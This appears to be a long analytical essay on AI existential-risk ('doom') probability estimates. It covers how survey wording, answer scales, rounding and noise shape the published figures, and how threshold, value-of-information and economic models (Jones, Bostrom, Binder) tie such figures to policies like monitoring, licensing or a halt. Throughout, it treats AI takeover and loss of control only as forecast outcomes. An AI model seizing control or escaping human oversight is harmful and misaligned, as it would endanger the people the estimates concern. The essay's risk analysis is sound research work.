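Part of what looks like noise comes from people answering different questions. Christiano's own estimates from 2023 range from 11% to 50%:

| What he was estimating | Figure |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Most humans die, from any cause, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
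| Any AI takeover, including by systems that other AIs build | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| AI systems that humans build take over, if nobody tries to prevent it | 50% |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano's doom figure as 46%, close to the 50% of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and far above the 20% of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. If the list had used Christiano's 22% estimate for an AI takeover, he would have appeared next to Bengio, even though his beliefs were the same.

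The figures that circulated in September 2026 have the same problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three of them. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would lower the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be 40%.

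Some figures are only lower limits. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at "at least" 10%, a risk he considers absurdly high. Someone who believes the chance is 15% and someone who believes it is 60% could both say "at least 10%".

Figures also change as people retell them. The Los Angeles Times reported Hubinger's time frame correctly in the body of its article, but the summary at the top gives it as "this decade", which leaves about four years. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is only about a 4% risk over four.

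The figures also refer to different catastrophes. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg* via Insider.gr. AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and says it doesn't know how much of the probability its respondents assign to extinction. Headlines often mention only extinction.

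Leaving out the number doesn't solve these problems. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers can't tell from that phrase whether his estimate has gone up or down since 2023.

### Rewording the question

AI Impacts tests how much wording matters by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen researchers. One version is about the chance that future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Another limits this to the next 100 years. The third is about the same outcome, but only if it results from humans being unable to control advanced AI.

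In 2023 the medians were 5% for the general question, 5% for the next 100 years and 10% for loss of control. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than the catastrophe. The questions were assigned at random, so the wording probably explains most of the difference. The 100-year limit had little effect even on the mean, which was 16.2% without it and 14.4% with it. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or may not have paid much attention to the limit.

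A twofold difference between medians also exaggerates how differently the groups answered. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the share of researchers who gave a chance of about 10% or more, which ranged from 41% to 51% across the wordings. Because so many people choose 5% or 10%, a shift of ten percentage points in this share can double the median. The article also reports the 5% median as the mean, which was more than three times as high, so the choice of average changes the headline figure more than the choice of wording does.

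AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the combined median would have been below 10% if a few in every hundred had answered lower. Concern probably rose somewhat, but saying that researchers' estimate of the risk has doubled would overstate the change.

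The same researchers were much more sensitive to wording when they forecast dates. In 2023, some estimated the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others named the year when the probability would reach 50%, and their answers put it only 17 years away. In the latest survey, the 50% date was 2042 for questions about all tasks and 2098 for questions about all occupations, although the two sound almost equivalent.

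By comparison, doom figures that differ by a factor of two look fairly stable. But AI Impacts changed only the content of the extinction question, and didn't test whether researchers would answer differently on a different scale.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how the answer scale affects the public's estimates. Some people estimated the chance of extinction as a percentage. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, the second group's probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

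The second group's instructions differed in two ways, so the result doesn't show whether the format or the examples caused the drop. People who have just read about lightning may take 1 in 300,000 as a normal size for a frightening risk, while people answering in percentages may use 5% to mean "small". Neither answer is obviously closer to what they believe, and many people may have had no particular number in mind before they were asked.

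A single poll in which the public puts the chance of extinction at 5% is therefore almost no evidence of the order of magnitude people believe. The change in instructions moved answers by a factor of nearly a million, while the range from 1% to 50% spans a factor of 50. Two polls with identical instructions could still show whether people are becoming more worried.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that AI researchers' answers are more solid. A researcher who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also answer 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if all those answers meant tiny probabilities too. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody else has found such a large effect. Finally, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of superhuman machines give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other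 researchers, although their figures should be lower if careful thought led people to much lower numbers.

The point about whole numbers rules out simple rounding, but a scale from 0 to 100 may still make people think of larger numbers in the first place. The comparison with researchers who have thought more is also weak, because people who already find AI dangerous have more reason to think about it. The obvious next step would be to ask half of a sample of AI researchers for a percentage and the other half for "1 in X", with no examples. If the two groups' answers were within a factor of two or three of each other, the published medians would be much more credible. If they differed by a factor of a thousand, we could learn little from the 5% and 10% medians about how large researchers think the risk is.

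A survey can also offer ranges for people to choose from. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question, with ranges as the answers, to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was 40–60%, against the AI researchers' 5% in 2023. The ranges may have contributed to the difference, but nobody can tell how much, because the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, more than two years had passed, and the question now included the word "unimpeded".

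### Round numbers and the meaning of 50%

Doom figures cluster on a few round numbers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. A researcher who uses only 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, and picks whichever is closest in log-odds, would answer "10%" for any probability from about 7% to 16%, and "5%" for any from about 2% to 7%.

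An answer of "1%" has no such lower limit. It could come from someone who believes 2%, 0.1% or one in a million, unless that person is willing to answer 0% or use a decimal. AI Impacts accepts that tiny fractions of a percent might better represent many of the 0% and 1% answers. Substituting them would hardly affect the median or the mean, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know how unlikely sceptics think AI doom is.

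The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari infer how much a person rounds from their answers to many questions. They treat a person's 50% as a wide range if that person answers only 0%, 50% or 100% throughout a survey, and as more exact if the person also gives answers such as 37% and 62%. A listener can rarely do this with a doom figure, because people usually give only one. Unrounded figures aren't necessarily more precise. Christiano's 22% is the sum of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by those systems' successors, and he didn't claim to know either part that exactly.

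An answer of 50% is hard to interpret because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea how likely something is, as the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found. Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, which could mean that he weighed the arguments and found them balanced, or that he has no idea how things will turn out. The Harvard audience's median was also in the middle range, and so was the median answer when AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that an argument for explosive AI progress was broadly correct.

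Asking about several outcomes can help show whether someone's 50% is an estimate or just means "I don't know". Someone who gives 50% each to extinction, a takeover that leaves survivors and a good future has assigned 150% to mutually exclusive outcomes, and probably means "I don't know". Christiano's figures vary sensibly between outcomes, so his 46% is unlikely to mean that.

People who answer 50% only because they have no idea raise a survey's mean more than its median. Suppose 5% of the researchers in the latest survey did this. Without them, the mean would fall from 18.2% to about 16.5%, while the median would probably stay at or near 10%.

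### What does Toby Ord claim for his estimates?

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century at about 1 in 10. The caption to his table of estimates gives a margin of error of a factor of three either way, which one commentator found surprisingly narrow. The commentator thought some estimates on a subject like this could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 50. The possible error is also larger in one direction, because a risk of 1 in 10 could be a hundred times too high but at most ten times too low.

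One reader interpreted Ord's "factor of 3" more modestly, as a description of how coarsely he rounded and how far he expects new information to move him. Many entries in the table are powers of ten. If Ord rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, rounding alone could move an estimate by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. On this reading, Ord isn't claiming that the true risk lies within that range, and there may be no "true" value to compare a personal probability with.

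But not every entry is a power of ten. Ord gives 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity, and 1 in 50 for a group of other risks that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopias. These differ by a factor of only 1.7, so his own caption doesn't support ranking one above the other. Larger gaps are more reliable. His 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is 33 times his figure for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000. If both are wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 3.7 or as high as 300, and unforeseen risks would still be the larger risk.

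Ord's 1 in 10 is also hard to compare with other people's estimates, because he doesn't define "unaligned AI" precisely. The commentator couldn't tell whether it includes AI systems that make catastrophic mistakes while trying to follow instructions, or systems that obey a dictator.

### Which differences are larger than the noise?

Christiano's remark gives a rough scale for comparing two people's figures. Suppose each person has a settled view, and their answers vary around it with a standard deviation of a factor of two in odds. The table shows how often the person with the lower settled view would give the higher figure.

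| Settled views | Ratio of the odds | Answers come out in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 1.2 | 42% |
| 5% and 10% | 2.1 | 22% |
| 10% and 20% | 2.3 | 20% |
| 10% and 50% | 9 | 1% |
| 1% and 10% | 11 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 111 | Less than one in a million |

Two people who say 10% and 20% may not disagree at all, but two who say 0.1% and 10% almost certainly do, as long as they are answering the same question on the same scale. Doubling the noise, to a factor of four in odds, would put 1% and 10% in the wrong order 11% of the time, but 0.1% and 10% less than 1% of the time. These calculations leave out the effect of a format like "1 in X", which could be much larger than any difference in the table if experts respond to it as the public did.

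AI researchers' answers vary much more than this noise would explain. The middle half of the December 2024 answers ran from 1% to 25%. If the researchers' log-odds follow a bell curve with that middle half, noise like Christiano's would account for about 7% of the variance, and noise twice as large would account for 29%. Either way, most of the variation is disagreement that would remain if each researcher answered the question many times. The bell curve is an approximation, and researchers who have barely considered the question may give even noisier answers.

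Lasting disagreement also means that most of these people must be far from the right answer. AI Impacts makes the same point about its respondents' predictions in general, although the group's average could still be good. But the averages depend heavily on who answers. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of people who work on AI risk, found clearly higher averages than three earlier anonymous surveys. A commenter had considered whether people give lower figures in public than they do anonymously, but that can't be the main explanation, because the earlier surveys were anonymous.

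How much thought AI researchers have given the subject seems to make little difference to their answers. In 2023, those who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts uses this to show that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the result, and it is good evidence for that. But it also raises some doubt about how much information the 5% carries, since people who had hardly considered the question typically gave the same answer.

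Agreement can also come from copying. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which hundreds of AI models answered AI Impacts' general question five times at each setting. Their headline figure of 10% matches the researchers' median from December 2024. The models learned from text that probably included many published doom figures, so their 10% is not an independent estimate. Even so, all five runs named the same main cause of catastrophe in only 72% of cases.

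People who discuss AI risk read each other's figures too. One researcher posted his own estimates in reply to Christiano and noticed that many were close to Christiano's. He guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject.

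## When is a rough probability good enough to decide on?

A noisy doom figure can be good enough to act on if every value it might plausibly stand for leads to the same decision. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called her views techno-optimistic because her doom figure was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who mention this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower. Judging whether 15% is high or low for practical purposes requires knowing what someone proposes to do about the risk and what it would cost.

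### The threshold

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A policy that removes a fraction r of the risk lowers the probability by r × p, so on average it saves r × p × L. If the policy costs C, it is worth adopting when r × p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the policy's decision threshold. C and L can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one.

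In this invented example, the catastrophe would cost 100. Monitoring AI companies costs 0.02 and removes 5% of the risk. Strict licensing of powerful AI systems costs 0.5 and removes 10%. A long halt to AI development costs 15, mostly in lost growth and medicine, and removes half. The last three columns show each policy's net benefit, r × p × L − C, if the risk is 1%, 10% or 50%.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
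|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.02 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.03 | 0.48 | 2.48 |
| Strict licensing | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | −0.40 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Long halt | 15 | 50% | 30% | −14.50 | −10.00 | 10.00 |

A government that puts the risk at 1% should adopt only monitoring. At 10% it should add licensing, and at 50% it should adopt all three. Raising the estimate from 10% to 12% doesn't change the decision, because none of the thresholds lies between those two figures.

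Even if a threshold did lie between 10% and 12%, a mistake would cause only a small loss. A government on the wrong side of a threshold loses r × L times the distance between the right probability and the threshold. With a policy that removes half the risk, it would therefore lose at most 1 by saying 10% instead of 12%, whereas by saying 10% instead of 50% it would lose the halt's whole net benefit of 10.

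### Thresholds in aviation security and medicine

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the same rule to a probability that is hard to estimate. They calculated how likely another attack like 9/11 would have to be for each security measure to pay for itself, and left officials to judge whether the real probability was higher. A second barrier to protect the cockpit while its door is open would pay for itself if the yearly chance of an attack that would otherwise succeed was above 0.5%. For arming pilots, the chance would have to be above 2%. Air marshals, who cost $1.2 billion a year, would pay for themselves only if there were more than two such attacks every year.

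An official who couldn't choose between 1% and 10% could therefore approve the barriers and reject the marshals. Only the decision about armed pilots would depend on which figure was right.

For an event that can happen only once, a threshold above 100% means no probability is high enough. If the halt in the example removed only a tenth of the risk, its threshold would be 150%, so even someone certain of doom should oppose it.

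Stewart and Mueller judge policies by their average results. Governments normally do the same, because they can absorb losses that would ruin a person. But nobody would survive extinction, so a cautious government might reasonably act even when the probability is below the threshold.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic model for medical decisions, which recommends treatment when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the treatment does the same harm to everyone who takes it, B is rL − H and the threshold becomes H/(rL), which is the policy rule with harm in place of cost.

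Patients can also weigh the harms differently. A patient who minds the side effects twice as much has twice the threshold, even if she agrees with her doctor about every medical fact. Similarly, two people can agree about the risk from AI and disagree about policy. If one would support licensing at a risk of 5%, another who gives its downsides twice the weight would want a risk of 10%.

They also warn that doctors sometimes define a disease by the event they hope to prevent, such as a new blood clot, and then count that event twice, in the probability and in the harm. The warning applies to AI too. Someone who sees a 20% chance that people lose control of an AI system, and thinks half of those cases would end in catastrophe, has a doom figure of 10%, twice the licensing threshold. If they then halve L because only half the cases end badly, they discount the danger twice, which raises the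 threshold to 10% and makes licensing seem barely to break even.

### What would a better estimate be worth?

Suppose a government thinks a thorough investigation would put the risk at 1%, 10% or 50%, and considers these equally likely. If it has to decide now, it can use the average, 20.3%, and adopt monitoring and licensing but not the halt. The value of information is how much better it would do, on average, if it knew the investigation's result before deciding.

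The investigation has no value for the decision on monitoring, because the government would adopt monitoring whatever the result. The government would drop licensing only if the investigation found a probability of 1%, and doing so would avoid a loss of 0.40. That finding has a one-in-three chance, so the investigation is worth about 0.13 for the licensing decision. For the halt, a finding of 50% would lead the government to act and gain a net benefit of 10 that it would otherwise miss. That finding also has a one-in-three chance, so the investigation is worth about 3.3 for that decision.

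An investigation can be useful without settling the whole question. One that revealed only whether the risk was 50% would still be worth 3.3 to the halt decision. It would be worth nothing to the licensing decision, because if the risk wasn't 50%, the average of the two lower values, 5.5%, would still be above the licensing threshold. An investigation that revealed only whether the risk was 1% would be worth 0.13 to the licensing decision and nothing to the halt decision.

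The investigation does have to be fairly reliable. Suppose it reports "50%" in 80% of cases where that is the right answer and in 20% of cases where it isn't. A government that halted AI development on such a report would sometimes do so when the risk was only 1%. With these error rates, the value of the investigation falls from 3.3 to about 1.0. If both error rates were above 29%, the government would do better to ignore the report. This is a demanding standard for a doom figure, because nobody knows the error rate of any method for producing one.

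The benefit lost by waiting for the result can also exceed the value of having it. At the average risk, licensing has a net benefit of 1.53. If the delay would lose more than about 9% of that, the government should license first and investigate afterwards.

In reply to *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, someone who sets priorities for a living said they would rather have widely credible estimates than billions of dollars for reducing the risk. Both views could be right. In the example, better estimates don't help someone choosing whether to monitor AI companies, but they are very valuable to someone considering a halt.

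### Is anything above 1% enough?

According to Fortune (2025), Yoshua Bengio says extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable". Most people would feel the same about boarding an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing, but cancelling a flight takes little sacrifice and removes the whole risk of that flight crashing, so even a very small chance of a crash justifies it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio gives the 1% as a reason to try many technical approaches to making AI safe. That takes much less sacrifice than halting AI development, and a risk below 1% could easily be enough to justify it.

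*Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* makes the argument more systematically. Its author thinks that nuclear war, pandemics and other threats each have less than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If so, AI is the largest such risk whether its probability is 1% or 50%, so a more exact figure wouldn't change the ranking. The author also doubts that anyone would drop a safety project on learning that the risk was 5% rather than 95%.

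The ranking argument is sound if the other estimates are right. Someone who puts AI risk at 1% but accepts Toby Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity would not rank AI first. One reader also replied that the largest risk isn't always the best one to work on, because people may be able to do more about a smaller one.

Knowing only that the probability is above 1% is also enough if the loss is enormous. If the loss in the example were 100,000 instead of 100, perhaps because the catastrophe would prevent trillions of future lives, the threshold for the halt would fall from 30% to 0.03%. Probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50% would then all justify the same three policies, but so would 0.1%, and even 0.01% would justify strict licensing.

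Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. They accept that even without counting future generations, a 1% risk of billions of deaths would mean governments should spend orders of magnitude more on prevention and consider stopping AI development. Because these measures are so drastic, they think the 1% estimate needs better evidence.

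A huge loss doesn't always produce a tiny threshold, though, because the cost of a policy may also include a risk to humanity. Suppose a long halt prolongs people's exposure to threats that AI could have helped prevent, adding a 1% chance of an equally bad catastrophe. When L is 100, this adds 1 to the cost and raises the threshold from 30% to 32%. When L is 100,000, it adds 1,000, and the threshold is about 2%. Increasing L further won't push the threshold below 2%, so a 1% risk would not justify the halt however much is at stake.

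The person who would pay billions for better estimates gave another example, deciding whether to race a rival to build advanced AI. Racing may make the rival less likely to misuse AI but an accidental catastrophe more likely. Suppose it lowers the risk from misuse by one percentage point and raises the risk of an accident by a fifth. If the accident risk is 1%, racing adds 0.2 points to it and is safer overall. If the accident risk is 10%, racing adds 2 points and is more dangerous. The essay's author answers that a 1% chance of extinction should already make everyone very cautious. But when both options carry a risk of extinction, being cautious doesn't settle which one to choose.

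If a government has the political support to pass only one law, the best choice is different at each of the three estimates in the example. Monitoring is best at 1%, licensing is narrowly best at 10%, and the halt is best at 50%. The halt is now the best choice only if the risk is above 36%, because its net benefit must be greater than licensing's, not just greater than zero.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that adopting one expensive policy can make another not worth its cost, even when a government is free to adopt both. In one example, two catastrophes will each halve people's consumption on some future date. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and on that date. People would give up as much as 40% to avert one, but after paying for that they would give up only 33% of what is left to avert the other, so they should avert just one. Monitoring is too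 cheap for this to matter, but it might matter for a long halt.

The example also shows that a second danger can make averting the first more worthwhile. People would give up 33% to avert one catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40% if they also faced another. The other catastrophe will make them poorer, so the consumption they can save is worth more to them.

With extinction, further dangers have the opposite effect. Suppose a policy eliminates one danger that has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If unrelated dangers from AI also have a 5% chance of doing so, the policy lowers the total risk from 9.75% to 5%. If they have a 90% chance, it lowers the total only from 90.5% to 90%. The policy does about a tenth as much good in the more dangerous world, because another danger will probably kill the people it saves. In the threshold rule, r falls faster than p rises.

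The essay's author uses a similar comparison to argue that the starting risk matters little. The author claims that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% makes the expected value of the future ten times greater, as does cutting it from 99% to 90%. The first figure is wrong, because that cut raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 99%. Both cuts remove nine percentage points, so they are worth the same under the threshold rule. But the first eliminates 90% of the risk and the second about 9%, so a policy that achieves one might not achieve the other.

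### How much would the policy help?

Someone who knew the risk was exactly 10% would still need an estimate of r to use the threshold rule. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) examine the $75 billion a year that the United States added to its domestic counterterrorism spending after 2001. If the added spending removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself provided the country would otherwise suffer an attack as costly as 9/11 about every two and a half years. If it removed 10%, it would pay for itself only if the country would otherwise suffer about four such attacks a year.

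Estimates of what AI policies would achieve could easily be that uncertain. If licensing might remove anywhere from 2% to 20% of the risk, its threshold could be anywhere from 25% down to 2.5%. A government that knew the probability of doom was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to adopt licensing.

The p in the formula is also the risk if nobody adopts the policy, which isn't what most people mean by their doom figure. Suppose someone gives a doom figure of 25% and expects an even chance of a long halt that would halve the risk. They must think the risk is 33% without the halt and 17% with it. The 33% is the figure to compare with the halt's threshold of 30%, and it favors the halt. Using the 25% would wrongly count them as an opponent, because that figure is below the threshold only because it includes the chance that the halt happens.

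Christiano's figures avoid this confusion. He put the probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15% overall and 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. These figures imply that he expected people's efforts to remove 70% of the risk, but they don't show how much any single policy would contribute.

It is more useful to compare the probability of catastrophe with and without a particular policy. The policy is worthwhile if it lowers that probability by more than C/L, which is 0.02 percentage points for monitoring, 0.5 for licensing and 15 for the halt. If one person puts the risk at 10% and another at 50%, but both expect licensing to lower it by one percentage point, they should both support licensing.

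That difference is also hard to estimate, and people may be no better at it than at estimating the total. But they would at least be arguing about what licensing does, and some of its effects, such as how many dangerous systems inspectors catch, are easier to study than extinction.

### Asking for a policy instead of a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction by AI for decades, wants people to stop exchanging doom figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his thread explaining why. He wants to know the probability of doom given particular actions. He also says that people with the same number can have wildly different models of the world, that few people have enough training in calibration to give a meaningful figure, and that the number works socially like an astrological sign. He suggests asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you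 think would prevent extinction?"

An answer to this question, such as "a treaty that stops all large training runs", shows what someone thinks the danger is and how hard they think it would be to avoid, which a doom figure like "30%" does not. One reader recalled making no progress in an argument about the value of free speech until the two of them discussed specific rules for social media and quickly agreed on them.

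But other readers found the question hard to interpret. One asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, since an American regulator, a group of governments and the staff of the leading AI companies can do very different things. Another said that no policy reduces the risk to zero, and couldn't tell whether "prevent" meant a remaining risk of 50%, 10% or 1%. Someone else suggested a risk no higher than that from nuclear war. A policy that is both necessary and sufficient may not exist, because if either of two policies would be sufficient, neither is necessary.

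Some of this is pedantic. One defender of the question said that a person who asks what it would take to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new hinge will work. A critic replied that fixing a door is far easier than predicting the future. Nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would prevent a German invasion of France for 50 years, but people could sensibly have discussed which policies would make peace more likely.

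The critic's point matters in practice because requiring a policy to be "sufficient" rules out policies that are worth having. If the risk is 50% and each of the three policies in the example removes its share of whatever risk the others leave, together they would lower it to about 21%. Hardly anyone would say that leaving a 21% chance of extinction counts as preventing it, but the policies still have a combined net benefit of 13. Yudkowsky's question also leaves out cost, so two people who agree that a policy is sufficient may disagree about whether to adopt it.

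One reader who works on preventing an AI takeover thought the most valuable numbers are probabilities of a bad outcome given certain facts about AI and a certain strategy for reducing the risk. Yudkowsky says he wants something close to this from a probability, and the threshold rule requires probabilities of this kind.

### Policies that are worthwhile at any estimate

In the example, monitoring is worthwhile at any risk above 0.4%, so it nearly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of being helpful even if the risk is negligible. It would fully meet that standard if it had other benefits worth at least 0.02, perhaps from exposing fraud or security flaws. In general, a policy with other benefits worth b has a threshold of (C − b)/(rL), which falls to zero once those benefits cover the cost.

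A government can also justify such policies to people who think every doom figure is nonsense, and it doesn't have to wait for experts to agree.

However, a policy that is acceptable at every estimate may do too little if the risk is high. The next table gives the combined net benefit of the policies in the example, again assuming that each policy removes its share of the risk the others leave.

| Policies adopted | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
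|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.03 | 0.48 | 2.48 |
| Monitoring and licensing | −0.38 | 0.93 | 6.73 |
| Monitoring, licensing and a halt | −14.95 | −9.80 | 13.11 |

A government that adopts only monitoring never does worse than one that does nothing. But if the risk is 50%, monitoring alone leaves a risk of 47.5% and gives up a further benefit of 10.6. Adopting all three policies when the risk is 1% would be a larger mistake, at about 15. With different costs, the first mistake could easily be the larger one, so neither doing only what is safe at every estimate nor preparing for the worst is always the more cautious choice.

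A government might avoid this choice by starting with cheap policies and adding stronger ones if the evidence points to a higher risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. Monitoring may then be worth much more for the information it provides than for the risk it removes. If the government was ready to halt AI development, even a one-in-ten chance of discovering in time that the risk was 50% would add about 0.33 to the value of monitoring, which is more than 16 times what monitoring costs.

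The plan works only if the evidence arrives early enough and people can agree on what it means. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it may be too late by the time anything concrete appears.

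## Which AI policies turn on whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 50%?

In published models of AI policy, the best choice sometimes changes between 1%, 10% and 50%, but an assumption about something else often matters just as much. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is about how long society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them. In the simplest version, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. Another year is worth the danger as long as

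v(c) < g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones sets today's v at 6, and it rises as people get richer because they have more to lose. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should switch the AI off when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, it takes 40 years. By then people consume about 55 times as much as today, after running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is already below 6. The best choice is then never to run the AI, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

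In economics, risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, and it equals 1 for log utility. At a risk aversion of 2, under the same formula, society would stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

A doom figure is more like a single gamble than a yearly risk. In slides from July 2025, Jones gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for faster growth. The limit is 33% under log utility, but 2% or less with a risk aversion of 2 or 3. People with log utility should therefore accept a 10% risk and refuse a 50% risk, while more cautious people should refuse both. If AI also halved death rates, the limit for the more cautious people would rise to about 25%, so they too should accept a 10% risk. Their limit rises because someone who is already rich gains little from more consumption but still gains a lot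 from more years of life.

Jones's model may also exaggerate what people would give up by refusing the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to include economic growth from sources other than AI. This weakens the case for taking a high risk, since people would get some of the extra consumption without AI.

### When should anyone launch superintelligence?

Longer lives matter even more in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that a superintelligent AI could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. People could then expect to live about 1,400 more years, compared with 40 without it. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

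(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%, so 1%, 10% and 50% all lead to the same choice. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, and a 50% risk would be too high.

Society could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting costs lives, because about one person in 40 dies each year in Bostrom's model. His assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

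P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k)

The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The discount rate, ρ, is how much less people value a year of life for each year they wait for it. The last term, k, is the speed of safety progress. If research removes a fraction s of the remaining risk each year, k = −ln(1 − s).

The table shows how long to wait for each starting risk. Bostrom gives no results for 10%, so those come from the formula, which reproduces his results for 1% and 50%. Only the last column includes discounting.

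| Share of risk removed each year | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 1% | Wait from 10% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 50%, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | Forever |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | None | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | None | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.04% | None | 1.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

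At a 1% risk, launching immediately is best in all of these cases. The difference between 10% and 50% matters most when safety research removes about 10% of the risk each year. Even if the risk is known to be 50%, the best wait could be anywhere from zero to nine years, depending on how fast safety research progresses. If safety research achieves nothing, a 3% discount rate changes the advice at 50% from launching immediately to never launching, because it lowers the value of the extra centuries of life.

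All of these results count only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. His earlier research found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk to humanity's future. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He objects even though he is 58 and, in Bostrom's model, older people generally have more reason to want an early launch.

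Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers humanity's survival instead of individual lifespans. Waiting is still risky, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. In the model, the best time to launch AGI is when another year of safety research would raise humanity's chances of survival by no more than a year of other dangers would lower them.

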